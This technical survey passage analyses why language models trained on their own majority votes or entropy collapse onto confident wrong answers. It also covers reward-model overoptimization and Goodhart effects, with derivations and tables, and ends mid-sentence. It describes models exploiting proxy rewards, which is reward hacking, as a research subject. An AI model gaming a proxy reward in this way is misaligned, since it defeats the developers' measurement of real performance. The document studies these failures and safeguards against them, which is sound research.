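Whether the model collapsed depended more on the number of training problems than on the number of training steps. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, running 600 steps on each subset with 32 problems per step. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model began to exploit the reward. They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds, and the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

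Because the number of steps was fixed, the model was trained on each problem about 600 times in the smallest set but 37 or 38 times in the set of 512. The runs that did not collapse therefore repeated each problem the most. In the run with 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem soon agreed almost completely, yet its reward under the answer key stayed high.

He et al. attribute this to overfitting. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems by changing a small part of its behaviour, whereas training on many problems forces changes to all of it. Divergence from the starting model gives this some support, since after 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But a twofold difference does not by itself explain why one model remained stable and the other failed completely.

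They also tested a set of 32 problems on which the initial majority vote was nearly always wrong. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and kept problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. In a few early training steps, one or two votes were right, but after 100 steps every vote was wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

An experiment on single problems shows how both results can be true, because training can entrench an error on one problem while improving the model on another. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made it more confident. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained the model separately on each of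 six problems where the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and tested it on two different problems. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right.

These results suggest that it is fairly safe to train a model on a small set of test problems just before it answers them. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without labels, the majority-vote reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024. In the same comparison, training on DAPO-17k again led to early gains and later decline.

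Training on the test problems was probably safe because there were few of them, not because they were test problems. A service that kept updating one model on thousands of user questions would also be training at test time, but its risks would be closer to those of the larger training sets. Even with the small sets, not every problem was safe, since training can make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a problem it used to get right some of the time.

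### Why many problems collapse together

The calculation with 40% and 60% concerns one problem, so it cannot explain why a model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding offers an explanation based on the weights that problems share. The theory starts with a problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model answers plus with probability $p$, and the logit $z=\log[p/(1-p)]$ measures how strongly it leans towards plus.

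Suppose the model samples three answers and training uses REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, which multiplies the push from each sampled answer by its reward. A rewarded plus raises the logit by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and a rewarded minus lowers it by an amount proportional to $p$. Averaged over the three answers, the four possible votes contribute:

| Answers sampled | Probability | Push on the logit |
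|---|---|---|
| Three plus | $p^3$ | $1-p$ |
| Two plus, one minus | $3p^2(1-p)$ | $\tfrac23(1-p)$ |
| One plus, two minus | $3p(1-p)^2$ | $-\tfrac23p$ |
| Three minus | $(1-p)^3$ | $-p$ |

Multiplying each push by its probability and adding the results gives the average push, or drift. The two middle rows cancel, which leaves

$$F=p^3(1-p)-p(1-p)^3=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The drift is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, so training strengthens whichever answer is more likely. The drift is 0.048 at 60%, peaks at 0.096 when $p$ is about 79%, and then falls toward zero as the model becomes certain. Near certainty, the probability of the losing answer falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, much more slowly than in the table for the 60% answer, where each round reached the optimum.

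Now take $N$ problems. Ding writes the logit of problem $i$ as

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ is a direction in the weights that all problems share, and $\lambda$ is the strength of this coupling. In a language model, the shared direction might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With a step size of $\eta$, the average change per update is

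$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the mean drift over all the problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because a random batch contains any particular problem less often. The second does not shrink, because every problem in every batch acts on the shared direction.

If half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus by the same amount, their drifts cancel and the shared direction does not move. A small common shift upsets this balance. With logits of 0.5 and −0.5, the drifts are 0.058 and −0.058. Adding 0.1 to both logits changes them to 0.6 and −0.4, and the drifts to 0.067 and −0.047. The mean drift is now about 0.010, which pushes every problem further towards plus. If the shift grows large enough, the problems that leaned towards minus switch to plus.

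This does not happen on problems where the model is already confident. With logits of 2 and −2, the same shift gives drifts of 0.076 and −0.084, so the mean drift reverses the shift. The change happens at a logit of about 1.32, or 79% confidence, where the drift peaks. In the earlier two-group example of entropy minimization, the minority likewise survived only if the network was already fairly sure of its answers.

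Collapse therefore depends on whether the shared shift grows large enough before the model becomes confident on the individual problems. Once the model is confident enough on a problem, that problem stops amplifying the shift, but this takes time proportional to the number of problems, $N$. The shift grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$, so it has longer to grow when there are more problems.

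The theory also fits the experiment by He and colleagues, which used a fixed 600 steps. With a large training set, that is too few steps to make the model confident on most problems, but it may be enough for the shared shift to spread.

### Checking the critical number

Ding calculates how many problems are needed for the shared shift to win. Let every problem start with a logit of $a$ or $-a$, and let $\delta$ be the size of the initial common shift, which comes from random variation in training. While the problems are still uncertain, the shift grows by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, where

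$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{F^\star}{F(a)}$$

and $F^\star\approx0.0962$ is the peak drift. Setting the final shift $\delta e^\Lambda$ to one gives the critical number

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln[F^\star/F(a)]}.$$

For a coupling of 0.1, an initial shift of 0.01 and an initial logit of 0.5, the initial drift is 0.0576, so

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln100}{0.1^2\times\ln(0.0962/0.0576)}=\frac{4.605}{0.01\times0.514}\approx896.$$

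This confirms that the formula gives about 900, but that figure is too high for the model the formula approximates. When Ding solved the same equations numerically without sampling noise, $\Lambda$ needed to reach only 3.60, not 4.605, which gives about 700 problems. The formula leaves out a constant, because a problem's answer changes once the common shift exceeds its logit, which need not happen at exactly one.

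In full simulations with random votes and batches, the transition came at about 536 problems. These simulations had no fixed initial shift, since random votes and batches produced it during training. Ding estimates that its effective size was about 0.02. The formula is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude, and better at predicting how the critical number changes:

| What Ding varied | Range | Critical number of problems |
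|---|---|---|
| Coupling $\lambda$ | 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 down to 60 |
| Initial logit $a$ | 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 up to 8,740 |
| Answers per vote, with GRPO | 3 to 16 | 548 up to 1,557 |

The fitted scaling with coupling was $\lambda^{-2.22}$, close to the predicted $\lambda^{-2}$. When all the initial logits were 1.4 or more, no problem's answer changed in any simulation, even with 16,384 problems.

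In a typical collapse, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance when there are two possible answers. This happened even though the majority vote was right on 80% of the problems at the start.

The simulated transition at 536 problems looks close to the change that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512. However, Ding chose the coupling of 0.1 rather than measuring it in a language model, and a coupling of 0.035 would have put the transition at 5,750 problems, so the agreement is not evidence for the theory.

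### A test on a small Transformer

Ding also tested the theory on very small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the networks briefly with labels, to between 82% and 92% accuracy, and then continued without labels on the majority-vote reward.

One version was an ordinary network. The other computed its output as the difference between the network's score for the digits and its score with the two halves swapped. Any change that raised all the scores equally cancelled out, which removed the shared direction. The full test had 924 runs, with between 16 and 2,048 training problems:

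| Network | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| No shared direction | 0 of 168 |
| Shared direction added back strongly | 335 of 336 |
| Shared direction added back weakly | 132 of 168 |
| Ordinary network | 190 of 252 |

The ordinary network was also more likely to collapse when there were more problems. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more. Making the initial answers less certain increased collapse too, as the theory predicts.

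The network's design partly guarantees the zero in the first row. The network always reverses its answer when the two halves of the input swap places, so it cannot give the same answer to every possible input. The experiment confirms that blocking the shared direction prevents this kind of collapse, but preventing collapse does not guarantee good accuracy. When Ding instead added a bonus for varied answers to an ordinary network, the answers stayed balanced but accuracy still fell to chance.

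The theory did not reliably predict individual cases. Ding measured how strongly the problems affected each other in each initial network, and used this to simulate whether training would collapse. The simulations predicted the majority outcome of the runs in 71% of the combinations of network, setting and training-set size, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. However, the simulations ranked risk fairly well, giving a collapsing run a higher risk than a stable one in about 87% of pairs.

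The predictions also underestimated how often training would collapse. On average they gave a 46% chance, but 71% of runs collapsed. One network had almost no predicted growth in the shared shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because training changes how strongly problems affect each other, while the predictions used only the initial network. Ding did not test the theory on any pretrained language model.

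### When wrong votes still help

Wilson and colleagues point out that after TTRL training, the model's average accuracy on single solutions exceeded the initial accuracy of a majority vote over 64 solutions. This could not have happened if the model had simply converged to its initial majority answer on each problem, so some information must have passed from one problem to another.

They attribute this to batching. Training adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch and makes a single change to the shared weights. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, and wrong votes matter only if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

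To test this, Wilson and colleagues took solutions from five models and computed two updates from each set of solutions, one with majority-vote rewards and one with the answer key. They measured the cosine similarity between updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Different problems give different gradients even with correct labels, so they split the problems into halves and compared the vote-based update from one half with the answer-key update from the other. As a benchmark, they compared the two answer-key updates:

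| Model | Answer key and answer key | Vote and answer key | Corrected for sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column estimates the similarity for an unlimited number of problems, and sampling error can push this estimate above one. On all five models, the vote-based update points in nearly the same direction as the answer-key update. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the vote-based update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them.

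Wrong votes cancel if their errors point in unrelated directions. The sum of such errors grows with the square root of their number, while the useful part of the update, which many problems share, grows in proportion to the number of problems. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.022 between answer-key gradients. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong, with unrelated errors that are each as large as a typical problem's gradient. At the measured similarity, the combined error is 21% as large as the answer-key update for 256 problems and 7% as large for 2,560.

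This also explains why random mistakes in the labels can be harmless. If each reward has a 30% chance of being reversed, the average update shrinks to 40% of its length but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues instead reversed 30% of the rewards by a single rule, targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions. These errors did not cancel, so the average update lost its original direction.

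Their comparison has two important limits. First, it uses only problems on which some solutions were right and others wrong, which for Qwen3-4B-Base was 164 of 256. If all the solutions are wrong, training on the answer key produces no update, but training on the majority vote can still reward the most common wrong answer. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the problems where the vote is most likely to mislead.

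Second, it describes single updates, not the result of a long run. When Wilson et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways, the version trained on the answer key ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems. They measured how much the vote errors had in common at the start and after 10 and 20 updates, whereas the most stable runs in He et al. collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Ding's theory suggests why a model could improve at first and later collapse. Early on, the wrong answers differ between problems, so their effects cancel. Once a small shared preference begins to grow, more of the wrong votes favour the same kind of answer, and their effects reinforce each other. However, none of these studies has tracked a language model's vote errors from its early gains through to collapse.

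Wilson and colleagues also expect training to go wrong when it repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. The results of He and colleagues partly support this. After repeated training on 32 problems whose initial votes were wrong, every vote on those problems was wrong, but accuracy on other problems had improved.

### Which models last longest

The starting model strongly affects how long the gains last. He et al. measure this with the model collapse step, the first training step at which the majority-vote reward matches the true reward less than 1% of the time. They propose using it to choose a base model for later training with an answer key.

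Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to improve more when trained on the answer key. The collapse step predicted this improvement better than the gap between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and its chance in one. Finding the collapse step for all seven models took 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs it was meant to replace.

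The evidence is thin, however. With the settings that used the least compute, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The measure, as He and colleagues define it, also compares the majority-vote reward with the true reward, so developers would need correct answers to compute it, despite the paper's claim that none are needed.

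Additional training on worked solutions seems to delay collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200 in one experiment, while a related model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example answers improved at first and collapsed later. Both untuned models also started with higher entropy, and this greater uncertainty may have made them less stable, as Ding's theory predicts.

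In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from Qwen and Llama models trained on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They tested small training sets, incorrect labels and rewards computed from the model's own outputs. Qwen models improved on new problems in mathematics and science, which they had seen more of during pretraining. Llama models generally did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

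Models whose reward rose quickly tended to improve less, even when the labels were correct. Trained on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, which suggests they were memorizing. The variety of a model's answers did not predict whether it would improve.

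They then fine-tuned a base Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. The model now improved in all three settings, including the one where rewards came from its own outputs. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Extra pretraining on mathematics increased the benefit but could not replace the worked reasoning.

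## Comparison with reward-model overoptimization

Majority-vote and confidence rewards come from the same model that training changes. For tasks without an answer key, such as writing a summary, developers often take the reward from a separate network instead. This is a learned reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network's scores $r$ so that

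$$\Pr(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

fits their choices. A response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. The score is a proxy for human judgement, and optimizing it too hard eventually makes the responses worse.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracking this decline with human raters would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model's responses against one of the proxies and recorded the gold model's score.

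They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the language model generates $N$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, much as a hyperparameter search keeps the model with the best validator score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized model from the starting model. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed

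$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with different fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast it erodes. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. (The second has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small $d$.) They chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

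With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$N$ gold score would peak at about 1,400 responses and return to its starting value at about 200 billion. The second number is so much larger because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More labels also helped, though less predictably. Proxies of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped considerably. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

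The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their judgements as text. Larger judges and larger language models were both associated with higher gold ratings across 16 configurations, but the paper claims no universal law, partly because the same learned evaluator chose the checkpoints and rated them, so the optimizer's curse probably inflated the best ratings.

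### How many labels a given gain requires

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that $M$ comparisons can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. If the divergence may not exceed $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

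$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the labels carry no information about any other response. The best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, so with $n = 2pM$ and $pM = 1{,}000$, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many labels raise it only to 4.5.

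To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain for that proxy. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fits in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 95% to 96%.

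The theory sets an upper limit on the gain in true reward but does not explain why true reward later falls. To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the labels. With this proxy, the predicted and true rewards of the selected responses agree on average, so a larger divergence budget never lowers the expected true reward. The ideal proxy already includes the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Overoptimization therefore depends on errors in real reward models that the ideal proxy lacks.

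### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically, for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a flat-sided region, and each reward is a linear function on it. Training on a proxy moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the point reaches a boundary of the region, it moves along the boundary in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

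A triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ is enough to show this. Let the proxy be $x$ and the true reward $x+2y$:

| Position | Proxy $x$ | True reward $x+2y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start, $(0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sloping wall, $(1.5,\,0.5)$ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Corner, $(2,\,0)$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Let $\theta$ be the largest plausible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's increase per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the triangle, that length is 1 and $\theta$ is 63°, so the threshold is 0.89. The proxy increases by 1 per unit of distance on the way to the wall but only 0.71 along it. Training therefore stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest.

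The rule can also stop too early. If the true reward were $x-2y$, the angle would be the same, but sliding along the wall would raise the true reward from 0.5 to 2. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, and if the developers set $\theta$ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

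The rule of stopping training when the proxy's gains slow would not work well for entropy. For a two-class prediction with probability $p$ on the likelier class, entropy falls at a rate of $\log[p/(1-p)]$ per unit of $p$. This rate is 0.41 at $p = 0.6$, 2.2 at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.99$. Because entropy falls faster as the prediction approaches certainty, the rule would not stop training before collapse.

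### What plays the gold score

In experiments on label-free proxies, the withheld target labels have the same role as the gold model. For a classifier, they are a better standard than the gold model, which is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. Gao and colleagues call this imperfection the main limitation of their study. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so the results may not transfer to human preferences.

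Each picture has a fixed correct class, so one set of labels is enough to score any classifier on those pictures, however it was trained. But a language model can write responses that nobody has judged before, and each new response needs its own gold score.

A reward model stays fixed during a training run, so the language model's score rises only if its responses change. But entropy and majority-vote rewards depend on the language model's own probabilities, so training can raise them without leading the model to any new answers.

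This makes some failures very close to the starting model. Moving all the probability onto an answer that starts with probability $p$ takes a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$. In the earlier example, the wrong answer rose from a 60% share to 100%, which takes only 0.51 nats (units of natural logarithm). Exploiting an error in a reward model can take much more. If the starting model writes the faulty response once in 10,000 attempts, producing it every time takes 9.2 nats. A divergence limit that is strict for a reward model may therefore be far too loose for a label-free proxy.

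Giving the same answer to every problem is usually a larger change, because that answer is initially unlikely on most problems. If its initial probability is 1%, the required divergence is 4.6 nats per problem.

### Measuring the pressure in a search

Best-of-$N$ sampling gives a natural way to express the size of a hyperparameter search as a divergence. Suppose the candidates are independent and no two have the same score. Let $u$ be a candidate's position in the ranking of all possible candidates, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. One random candidate has a uniform $u$, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence between the two is

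$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula gives about 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and 6.6 for 2,000. The search by Musgrave and colleagues had 100 runs of 20 checkpoints for each method and task. The larger figure applies if all the checkpoints are independent, and the smaller one if those within each run are almost identical. The real figure is probably somewhere between, but calculating it would require knowing how similar the checkpoints are.

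Even with independent candidates, the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for language models. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice. If a model can give only two responses, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds $\log2\approx0.69$, however many samples it draws. The proof assumes independent draws, so it does not cover related checkpoints or adaptive searches.

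The divergence also measures how selective the search was, not how much adaptation changed the models. A search over ten settings gives a divergence of only 1.4 nats, even if one of them has a learning rate high enough to ruin the network.

Comparing a search with gradient training is difficult. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$N$ sampling for a similar gain, so they advise against using divergence to compare methods. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike. Adding a penalty on divergence ended the improvement earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence.

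During reinforcement learning without that penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If entropy minimization behaves similarly, the number of updates would be a reasonable substitute for $d$ within one run. However, that growth rate was observed in language models and may not hold for Tent.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

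In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, expected accuracy rises by about 3.3 points per unit of $d$, whether the search covers 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. This corresponds to the $\alpha$ term of the best-of-$N$ curve alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, and most of the decline described by $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart.

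Adding rare collapsed models produces a much steeper decline than their formula. The table compares the example in which 0.1% of candidates have collapsed with a curve of the form $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, fitted to the same starting point and peak:

| Candidates | $d$ | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Accuracy with rare collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 18 | 1.39 | 63.4% | 63.4% |
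| 100 | 1.90 | 63.0% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 61.5% | 26.0% |

The difference comes from how quickly the harm grows. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the loss is $\beta d^2$, so it grows in proportion to the divergence. The chance of finding a collapsed model at first grows in proportion to $N$, and therefore exponentially with the divergence. A developer who fitted the smooth curve to searches of up to 18 candidates would badly underestimate the risk of searching 1,000.

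Averaging also makes the reward-model curve look smoother than individual results. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-$N$ sampling with a small proxy selected these responses:

| Responses sampled | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
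| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, while the gold score jumps up and down. A developer who runs one hyperparameter search is in a similar position to someone who sees only this prompt, because the search returns one model, which may be good or useless even if the average over many searches changes smoothly.

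Gradient training on a label-free proxy doesn't always fail suddenly. ETA lost accuracy more slowly than it had gained it, and models trained on their own majority vote also declined slowly at first. How abrupt the decline appears therefore depends on whether developers choose among separate models or follow one model through training, and on how many results they average, as well as on whether the proxy is a reward model or a label-free one.

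### Retraining the proxy

Developers can respond to overoptimization by collecting new labels on the language model's current responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances $d$ from successive rounds add up. Dividing a total distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, gives

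$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With $k$ rounds, the gain from retraining is $\beta d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\beta d$, while going from nine to ten adds only $0.11\beta d$. This fits the diminishing returns that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes. Retraining does not change the part of the error in $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

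Unlike a reward model, entropy cannot be retrained. It is a fixed formula, so its value for a given set of predictions does not depend on how many labels the developer has. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the limit on expected gain is zero when the developer has no comparisons ($M=0$). Label-free proxies can still help in practice because a network's confidence reflects what it learned from source labels, and because the link between confidence and accuracy often holds after the distribution shift. More source labels may produce a better network, but they do not show whether that link still holds.

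Some label-free estimates have adjustable parts that new labels could improve, such as the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues or the curve that converts weighted flips into accuracy. But labels from the target domain would also let the developer measure accuracy directly, so their main use would be to check or replace the proxy.

One advantage of entropy over a reward model is that its simplest failure, the constant classifier, can be predicted from its formula. Nobody could have predicted from a reward model's training method that it would score a description of a tornado so highly as the answer to that riddle. Developers usually discover such errors by optimizing against the reward model and examining the results.

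Developers can check for a constant classifier before they trust a low entropy, but this check misses many other failures. There are $10^{1000}$ ways to assign ten classes to 1,000 pictures with full confidence. All have zero entropy, and only one is completely correct.

### The missing law for label-free proxies

A limited literature search found no fitted law that relates target accuracy to optimization pressure on a label-free proxy. The closest results measure parts of such a relationship. He and colleagues plot accuracy against training steps and separately measure divergence from the starting model, but do not fit a relationship between the two. Ding's formula predicts how many problems it takes for a model to collapse, but not how its accuracy changes along the way. Press and colleagues show accuracy rising and falling with the number of images over long runs, but give no general formula.

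For hyperparameter searches, the million checkpoints of Musgrave and colleagues could supply the data without any new training. Suppose a developer has $T$ trained models with known accuracies $A_i$, ordered from the lowest validator score to the highest. The expected accuracy of the best-scoring model in a random subset of $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{T}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{T}{n}}A_i ,$$

because model $i$ wins when the other $n-1$ models all come from the $i-1$ below it. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for language-model responses. Applied to one checkpoint from each run, it would show how accuracy changes with the size of the search while avoiding the problem of related checkpoints.

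Any law fitted this way would probably be specific to both a validator and a range of settings, since the share of collapsed models depends on both. For example, a curve fitted to the narrow search where soft neighborhood density worked well would have been useless for the wide search where that validator failed.

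## Safeguards and what they cost

No law predicts when a label-free proxy will fail, so developers rely on safeguards. Some change the proxy so that collapsed models no longer score well. Others limit how hard a search or training run can optimize the proxy, and still others check the result against separate evidence.

### Rewarding varied predictions

Entropy scores each picture separately, so a constant classifier can minimize it. Information maximization adds a reward for variety across pictures. With $p_i$ for the predicted probabilities on picture $i$ and $\bar p$ for their average over a batch of $B$ pictures, training maximizes

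$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i).$$

With ten equally common classes, the score works out as follows:

| Classifier | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy | Score $I$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" with confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Gives every class equal probability | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 10% |
| Always right with confidence | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 100% |
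| Confidently mistakes each class for the next | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0% |

The diversity term removes the incentive to collapse onto one class, but it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones that are equally varied.

It can also make training worse when some classes are more common than others. Suppose 91% of the webcam's pictures show cats and each other class makes up 1%. A perfect, confident classifier scores 0.50. Mislabelling most of the cats, so that each class gets a tenth of the predictions, raises the score to 2.30 and lowers accuracy to 19%.

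If all the predictions in a batch are nearly identical, the score stays near zero whichever class they favour, so it hardly resists collapse. Kang and Guo therefore pull the average prediction towards a reference distribution $\pi$, an estimate of how common each class is. Their loss is equivalent to

$$\mathcal L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi).$$

When $\pi$ is uniform and every prediction in a batch equals $p$, the loss is $(1-\lambda)H(p)$ plus a constant. It is lowest when all the probability is on one class if $\lambda<1$, and when the probability is spread evenly if $\lambda>1$. Information maximization is the case $\lambda=1$, where the loss is the same for every $p$. Kang and Guo prove that with $\lambda>1$ and any reference that includes every class, the best solution gives every class some probability. That rules out full confidence in one class,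 but in this worst case every picture still gets the same prediction.

The protection depends heavily on the reference. Kang and Guo estimate it before adaptation from the order in which the network ranks the classes on early pictures, because damage to the images distorts the probabilities more than the ranks. The table compares this with other references for CLIP:

| Reference | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
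|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.2% | 24.5% |
| True class distribution | 79.6% | 35.0% |
| Estimate from ranks | 79.5% | 34.9% |
| Average predicted probabilities | 68.0% | 23.4% |
| Probabilities from average logits | 58.5% | 14.6% |

A biased reference can thus make the network less accurate than it would be without adaptation. The near-perfect result for ranks is less impressive than it looks, because the classes in CIFAR-10-C are equally common and the estimation formula is designed to pull the class shares closer together. A strongly imbalanced target would be a harder test.

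A related problem is that even a perfect classifier's average prediction looks unbalanced on a small batch, since four pictures can show at most four classes. Kang and Guo weaken the alignment when the batch is small relative to the number of classes. With batches of four, this raised accuracy by 7.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 21.0 points on CIFAR-100-C. If pictures of one class arrive together, as when a webcam films the same cat for an hour, the method also needs a buffer of stored pictures.

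### When the diversity bonus works but accuracy still falls

Ding tested a diversity bonus on a language-model-style problem, using one of the small Transformers that compare sums of digits. The bonus was $\beta$ times the entropy of the average answer in each batch. In the simplified theory, a shift shared by all problems grows at a rate proportional to

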